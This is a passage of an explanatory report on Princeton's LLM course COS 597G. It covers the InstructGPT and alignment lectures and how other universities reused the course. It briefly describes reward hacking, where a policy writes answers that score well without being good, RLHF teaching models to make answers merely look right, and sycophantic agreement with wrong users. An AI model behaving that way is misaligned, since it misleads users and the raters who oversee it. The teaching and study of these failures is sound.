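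Ranking uses people's time efficiently, because ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. But the comparisons overlap, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI scattered them through the training data as if they were independent. OpenAI therefore processed all the comparisons from one prompt together.

Wang and Chen gave several reasons not to stop after the first stage. If the example answer says "great", ordinary fine-tuning penalises "amazing" as much as "sandwiches". A reward model can give similar scores to answers of similar quality. The reward model also scores the model's own answers, including its mistakes, for any number of prompts without more human work.

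However, the reward model is only reliable for answers like those it was trained on. As the main model changes, it may start to write unusual answers that get high scores without being good. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) − β × log(p_new(y | x) / p_fine-tuned(y | x))

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, for example, an answer that becomes ten times as likely as it was under the fine-tuned model loses 0.1 × log 10 ≈ 0.23 points. Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so one version of InstructGPT continued training on next-token prediction with ordinary text.

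InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, and people preferred its answers. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but more when told to be rude. It was not clearly better on social bias. Wang and Chen suggested that bias can be subtle, and that OpenAI had not told its labellers very directly to look for it. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, hedged too much, and struggled with instructions that had several conditions, such as a request for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

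Wang and Chen also asked, "What are we aligning to? The Labelers? The researchers?" About 40 contractors produced the training data, and OpenAI's researchers chose them and wrote their instructions. Other contractors, who had not worked on the training data, preferred InstructGPT too, so the model had not just learned the tastes of 40 people. But these contractors came from the same two companies, Upwork and Scale AI, so their preferences are weak evidence of what people in general want. OpenAI had not released any of the three datasets, so outside researchers could not examine the choices.

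### The alignment lecture

Devon Wood-Thomas gave the half-lecture on alignment on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Wood-Thomas (2022) began *AI Alignment and LLMs* with two definitions. Kenton and colleagues ask how to create an agent "that behaves in accordance with what a human wants". This doesn't specify which human, or how to find out what that person wants. Sam Bowman, an NLP researcher, informally asks how to get AI systems that already have useful skills to use those skills reliably for things we want. Bowman's definition fits language models well, since pre-training gives them many skills that they don't always use.

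TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, provides an example. Researchers asked GPT-3 for great investments with no risk. It recommended gold, silver and cryptocurrencies after a prompt in the style of a conspiracy theorist, and buying a house after one in the style of a blog post. After a "helpful" prompt, it had no comment. GPT-3's training rewarded plausible continuations, whether or not the advice was sound. Wood-Thomas distinguished this kind of failure from malicious use, where a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, and from a lack of ability.

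Misalignment can be a failure of outer or inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment means that the model learns this objective and still follows it in new situations. If a developer wants true answers but rewards answers that raters like, outer alignment fails when raters like confident mistakes. If the developer rewards only true answers, but the model learns to agree with the user because users in the training data were always right, inner alignment fails. This second failure would not show up until the model answered a user who was wrong.

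For language models, Wood-Thomas used the criteria from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a 2021 paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Under these criteria, an assistant is aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). It should try to do what the user asks, give accurate information with the right amount of confidence, and refuse to help with dangerous acts. These aims can conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with something harmful. Askell and colleagues accept that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures.

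They wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer. In one, a user asks why a command that would delete everything on the computer is not working. The worse answer offers a more forceful version of the command, while the better one warns the user. A model passes if it assigns the better answer a higher probability.

Askell and colleagues first tested prompting alone. They placed 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before the model's input. This prompt improved scores on the HHH tests, and larger models generally scored higher with it. It even helped on harmlessness, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text, and the prompt reduced that toxicity. The results are encouraging for a method that takes so little effort, but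 the researchers wrote the tests themselves and did not try to separate alignment from general ability. The models did best on the honesty questions but still made things up in conversation.

A long prompt takes up space in every input, so Askell and colleagues also trained a model to behave as if the prompt were there. This method, context distillation, trains the new model, without the prompt, to match the predictions the original model makes with it. This differs from training on the conversations. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but one fine-tuned on that list does not start every text with 64. Distillation worked about as well as prompting on many tests, though human raters chose the prompted model about 53% of the time.

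Making a model safer might also make it less capable, an effect researchers call an "alignment tax". On Python programming tasks, the prompt made small models worse but improved those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues found a small tax at every model size on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the conclusion in Wood-Thomas's slides that large models have no tax is slightly too strong. The test's format changed the scores by much more than the prompt did, so the tax is probably not important in practice.

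The lecture then returned to learning from preferences. Askell and colleagues compared models that learned only from good examples with models that also learned from worse ones. Including the worse examples gave much better results when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, but hardly better results when an answer was either right or wrong, as with code judged by whether it passes a test. This result supports OpenAI's decision to collect rankings for InstructGPT, where most requests had no single right answer.

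Human rankings are expensive, so Askell and colleagues also looked for free substitutes. They first trained preference models on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, scores from Reddit, and Wikipedia vandalism that editors had reversed. The models then needed fewer human comparisons to learn a new task, even when the task had little to do with those websites.

### Tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge

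Supervised fine-tuning requires people who can demonstrate a task, while RLHF only requires people who can recognise a good result, which is often easier. Wood-Thomas ended with tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge. If raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good, RLHF rewards both. RLHF may even hide the problem, since the model learns to make its answers look right.

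Askell and colleagues had already run into a mild form of this. When contractors compared models of different sizes in conversation, their preference for larger models grew steadily up to 13 billion parameters, but they hardly distinguished between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers did not think the two models were equally capable, and blamed the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to work quickly.

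Wood-Thomas pointed to proposals for "scalable" alignment, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. In one, by Irving and colleagues, two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. The hope is that the judge can more easily recognize a flaw in an argument once an opponent has pointed it out.

The lecture's example, from Bowman, was medical advice. The hard version is to get a model to give better advice than doctors, which could be extremely valuable but is expensive and dangerous to test. Researchers in 2022 could work on the easier version of getting a model to give better advice than most non-doctors, without using doctors or medical textbooks. Doctors could check the answers afterwards, so researchers could find out whether a method works before anyone relies on it for questions that no doctor can answer.

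## Did other universities reuse the course?

Yes. Instructors at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, named COS 597G as a source for their own courses, and two Georgia Tech students named it as a source for a set of slides. Several other courses share wording with it that is too specific to be chance. Reading lists also overlap, but this is weaker evidence because anyone teaching LLMs is likely to assign many of the same well-known papers.

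### Courses and slides that credit Princeton

The clearest case is the National University of Singapore (NUS), where WING, a research group led by Min-Yen Kan, opened a public course on LLMs in August 2023. According to WING.NUS's *CS6101 2310* (2023), the course drew on materials from COS 597G, Stanford's CS324 and Ryan Cotterell's course at ETH, and all the instructors had explicitly agreed to this.

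Kan's group also had students do the teaching, but in much larger teams. The schedule in WING.NUS's *Large Language Models* (2023) lists four to nine lecturers for nearly every class after the first two, plus a group of "supporters". Some titles, such as "Retrieval Based LLMs" and "Multimodal LLMs", are very close to Princeton's. Others are closer to Stanford's. "Adaptation", for instance, is also the title of a February 2022 class in Stanford's calendar. The last two classes covered harms and privacy, and no class has alignment in its title. Because the course mixed three sources, the schedule doesn't show how much of any class came from Princeton.

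Benyou Wang's course in Shenzhen started out as a much closer copy. Its plan, *CSC6203* (Wang, 2023), posted in August 2023, repeated Princeton's course description and learning goals in full and put COS 597G first in a short list of references. The schedule also had Princeton's columns for pre-lecture questions and "feedback providers".

The course changed before it began. Wang (2023) wrote a new description for the final website and credited a different course, Zhizheng Wu's, for "some concepts and the website template". The website kept the two columns but listed mostly teaching assistants as feedback providers, where Princeton had listed students. Two practical assignments made up 40% of the grade, and students gave no lectures apart from project presentations.

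The slides for the first class stayed closer to Chen's course. Wang (2023), in *CSC6203/CIE6021*, reused her explanation of the narrow and broad senses of "language model", her division of models into two sizes, and both of her project types. He linked to Princeton's GPT-3 lecture on a slide about in-context learning. He added three project types: a plug-in for an existing chatbot, an application, and a new model with at least 10 billion parameters. Students were to aim for more than 100 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

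Chen had asked her class whether the largest models always perform best. Wang kept the question and cited results from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The largest models were generally the least truthful. But he also cited work by Wei, Tay and Le on tasks where performance falls as models grow and then recovers in still larger ones.

Georgia Tech reused material from the course in a single lecture. In autumn 2024, Jonathan Zheng and Tarek Naous presented the InstructGPT paper there and acknowledged on their title slide that they took many slides from the Princeton lecture by Wang and Chen. For instance, they kept its advice on processing comparisons and its list of InstructGPT's simple mistakes.

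Zheng and Naous updated the beginning and end of the Princeton slides. They opened with examples of harmful output and invented references, to show why next-token prediction is not enough. Later they added work from 2024 on RLHF in many languages, and noted that RLHF is often unstable and requires training several models and generating text throughout training. They finished by pointing to the next class, on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. DPO did not exist when Wang and Chen gave their lecture.

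### Similar wording without a credit

Tao Yu's course at the University of Hong Kong, *DATA 8005 Advanced Natural Language Processing*, falls between the credited and uncredited cases. Yu (2024) listed COS 597G among related courses that students could consult, but did not name it as the source of his format. His slides still follow Chen's closely. Two students give a 60-minute presentation, send draft slides on Slack beforehand, and should "be prepared for lots of questions". The class then splits into groups of four or five, "depending on seating and enrollment". The discussion question at the end of the introductions, about what excites students most about LLMs, is also the same.

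Yu taught a third of the course himself, so his students had more preparation than Chen's before they took over. Instead of filling in Chen's question forms, they posted more than two questions or comments on Slack each week. He also let them use AI assistants, which he described as collaborators.

Two postgraduate courses at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology have the same title as Chen's, "Understanding Large Language Models". The catalogue entry for MSBD6000N (2024) is an edited version of her description with computer vision added. The entry for CSIT6000S (2025) is closer to the original. Neither entry cites a source.

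The copying is clear from a phrase that became outdated. In 2022, Chen wrote that LLMs had transformed the field "in the last 3-4 years", a period that went back to BERT. Both HKUST entries kept the phrase, but in spring 2025 it went back only to 2021 or 2022, well after BERT and GPT-3.

Washington University in St. Louis' *CSE 5610* (2025) shares less with Chen's course, but the overlap is still hard to explain by chance. Its overview includes a sentence from the Princeton opening slides about "teaching and discussing state-of-the-art papers about large language models". Yu and Wang also used this sentence. The two project types correspond to Chen's too, including the phrase "medium-sized language model", but both required students to design a new algorithm. Fine-tuning BERT on a new task, which Chen allowed, would presumably not have been enough.

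The Washington University course also had students ask questions instead of answering them. Each student had to submit one about a paper the day before class. Simple questions, such as how a method differs from earlier ones, did not count, so Chen's first sample question, a reading check on BERT and GPT, would not have counted either.

Georgia Tech's regular graduate course on LLMs resembles Chen's in wording and format. The autumn 2026 catalogue entry, *Large Language Models* (Ritter, 2026), covers "cutting-edge research topics surrounding pre-trained language models", where Chen's description has "centering around". Both descriptions then list technical foundations, fine-tuning and adaptation. In the full syllabus, *Natural Language* (Georgia Tech, 2026), two students work together on each lecture, the last 20 minutes are for students' questions, and classmates write feedback on presentations.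 Projects, like those in Chen's course, involve either fine-tuning a model or evaluating one to understand its "capabilities, limitations or risks".

The differences are mostly in what students do outside the lectures:

- The lecture is 30 minutes long and covers one paper.
- Before class, students write critiques that discuss a paper's strengths as well as its limitations.
- In the first week, each student has two minutes to recommend a recent paper, which the class may then read.
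- A programming assignment counts for 20% of the grade, and the project for 20% instead of Princeton's 40%.

The syllabus text is probably older than 2026. It schedules the two-minute presentations for 10 January, but the course runs in autumn, so Ritter seems to have reused the text from an earlier spring term. It is therefore unclear when the similarities to Princeton's course first appeared.

In each of these cases, the combination of the format with whole phrases from Chen's pages points to Princeton. The format alone would prove little, since paired student presentations are an obvious way to run a seminar. Another Georgia Tech seminar on LLMs used them in spring 2026, with extra students as "investigators" who examined a paper's data, challenged its claims or ran small experiments. Not every course on language models used this format. UMass Amherst's *CS 685, Spring 2022* (2022), which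 predates COS 597G, had recorded lectures, quizzes, homework and a midterm.

### How much do the reading lists prove?

Between 12 September and 21 November 2022, Princeton's schedule listed 26 required papers, counting the assigned section of the paper on Meta's OPT model as one. Four later reading lists contain between 4 and 19 of them:

| Course | Princeton's required papers on its list | Other similarities |
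|---|---|---|
| University of Virginia, CS 6501, spring 2024 | 19 of 26 | Four topics in the same order |
| Washington University, CSE 561A, spring 2024 | 12 of 26 | Course sentence and project types |
| Washington University, CSE 5610, autumn 2025 | 6 of 26 | Course sentence and project types |
| CUHK-Shenzhen, CSC6203, autumn 2023 | 4 of 26 | Copied description, with Princeton among the references |

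The last row shows that shared readings are a poor measure of borrowing. Wang copied Princeton's description and credited the course, but his list has only four of the papers. Anyone comparing only the readings would conclude that Virginia's course, rather than Shenzhen's, borrowed from Princeton's.

Courses can also share many papers because the papers are famous. BERT and InstructGPT are on all four lists, and it would be odd to teach LLMs without them. The six papers in CSE 5610 include those two, GPT-3 and chain-of-thought prompting. A long list will also contain many standard papers wherever it came from. The one in *CS 6501 Natural Language Processing* (2024) has 76 main papers, of which 17 were required at Princeton; the other two matches are supplementary readings. Counting the matches in a course that certainly did not use Princeton's list would show how many to expect without reuse.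 UMass Amherst's early course would be a good candidate.

The arrangement of the papers is better evidence than the total. Princeton had four classes in a row on in-context learning, calibration, reasoning and knowledge, with two required papers each. Virginia covered these topics in the same order, with a class on scaling and a second one on reasoning in between, and listed all eight papers under the matching topics. Some are not obvious choices, such as *Surface Form Competition*, which is about how a model can split its probability between different wordings of the same answer. This makes it fairly likely that Virginia's list drew on Princeton's, directly or through another course.

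Virginia left out seven papers, which also makes sense for a course taught in 2024. Four of them are the required readings on prompting methods that still involve training. Virginia more or less replaced them with classes on instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions), agents that use tools, and attacks that get around a model's safety training.

The indirect route is a real possibility, because Virginia's list is even closer to the one for *CSE 561A* at Washington University in St. Louis, which began on 16 January 2024, one day before the Virginia course. For five classes (human feedback, code, multimodal models, privacy and security), the two lists match on all four papers. Princeton required only three of those twenty papers. Either one instructor used the other's list or both worked from a third, and the dates don't show which.

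Ten of the 12 Princeton papers in CSE 561A are also on Virginia's list, so they may not have come directly from Princeton. Princeton assigned the other two, on prefix-tuning and prompt tuning, for the same session. CSE 561A also covers them in one class, along with LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model by training a small number of added parameters. Princeton had recommended the LoRA paper for that same session. The grouping may reflect a link to Princeton separate from Virginia's list, but three well-known papers on one subject could easily be grouped together by coincidence.

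### What Princeton took from Stanford

Chen's own course description closely resembles an earlier one from Stanford. Percy Liang, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Christopher Ré had taught a course there the winter before called "Understanding and Developing Large Language Models", a title Chen's matches except for "and Developing". They wrote in their description, *CS 324* (2022), that pre-trained models had transformed NLP, that they "form the basis of all state-of-the-art systems", and that they "give rise to new ethical and scalability challenges". Chen's description makes the same three points in the same order and in nearly the same words.

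The topics also overlap. Stanford covered sparse models and retrieval in a single February lecture, before Princeton's classes on them. Stanford's calendar has a part called "Beyond large language models", and Princeton's has a corresponding part called "Beyond Current LLMs". Stanford used its part for guest lectures and project presentations, while Princeton used its part for seven more sessions. Princeton's reading lists for each topic and rules for student lectures were also much more detailed than anything in Stanford's short description.

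A phrase in a later course description may look like Princeton's but come from Stanford's. The wording on ethical and scalability challenges in the HKUST postgraduate entries probably came through Princeton, since the sentences around it did. But a 2025 HKUST undergraduate syllabus describes a course that covers the "modeling, theoretical foundations, ethical considerations, and systems aspects" of LLMs and includes hands-on experience. That description follows a Stanford sentence that Chen did not use, so the syllabus need not have drawn on Princeton's.

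### What Princeton taught next

Princeton itself changed the format when Chen and Arora taught COS 597R in autumn 2024. They and a few guests gave the lectures rather than relying on students.

In Princeton's new course, students instead debated papers in 30-minute panels of five. One student presented a paper for eight minutes, two criticised it as conference reviewers would, and two defended it. This format made it harder for a student to present a paper well without ever questioning it, as was possible in 2022. The critics had to send their main objections at least two days ahead so that the defenders could prepare, and the group later wrote a two-page summary. Three other students took notes on each lecture and wrote them up for the class.

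Alignment also grew from half a lecture in 2022, which followed one class on human feedback, to four full sessions in 2024: learning from preferences, alignment, constitutional AI and "advanced topics in alignment". In constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model evaluates answers against written principles, replacing some of the human feedback. For the advanced session, students read a blog post and an interview about debate between AI systems, a proposal that Wood-Thomas had covered in 2022.

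The student panels discussed questions that could hardly have come up two years earlier. One was whether DPO is better than PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. Another panel covered a paper on inferring the principles behind people's preferences. Privacy, bias and toxicity, which had three classes in 2022, do not appear in any session title in the 2024 schedule. Three sessions still had no topic when Princeton posted the schedule, so these subjects may have come up there or within other lectures.

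Other universities have started to reuse COS 597R too. *Lecture #11* (Erdem, 2025), a lecture on LLMs at Koç University in Istanbul, credits the course first among three sources for much of its material. The lecture covers in-context learning, scaling laws and the open models of 2025.
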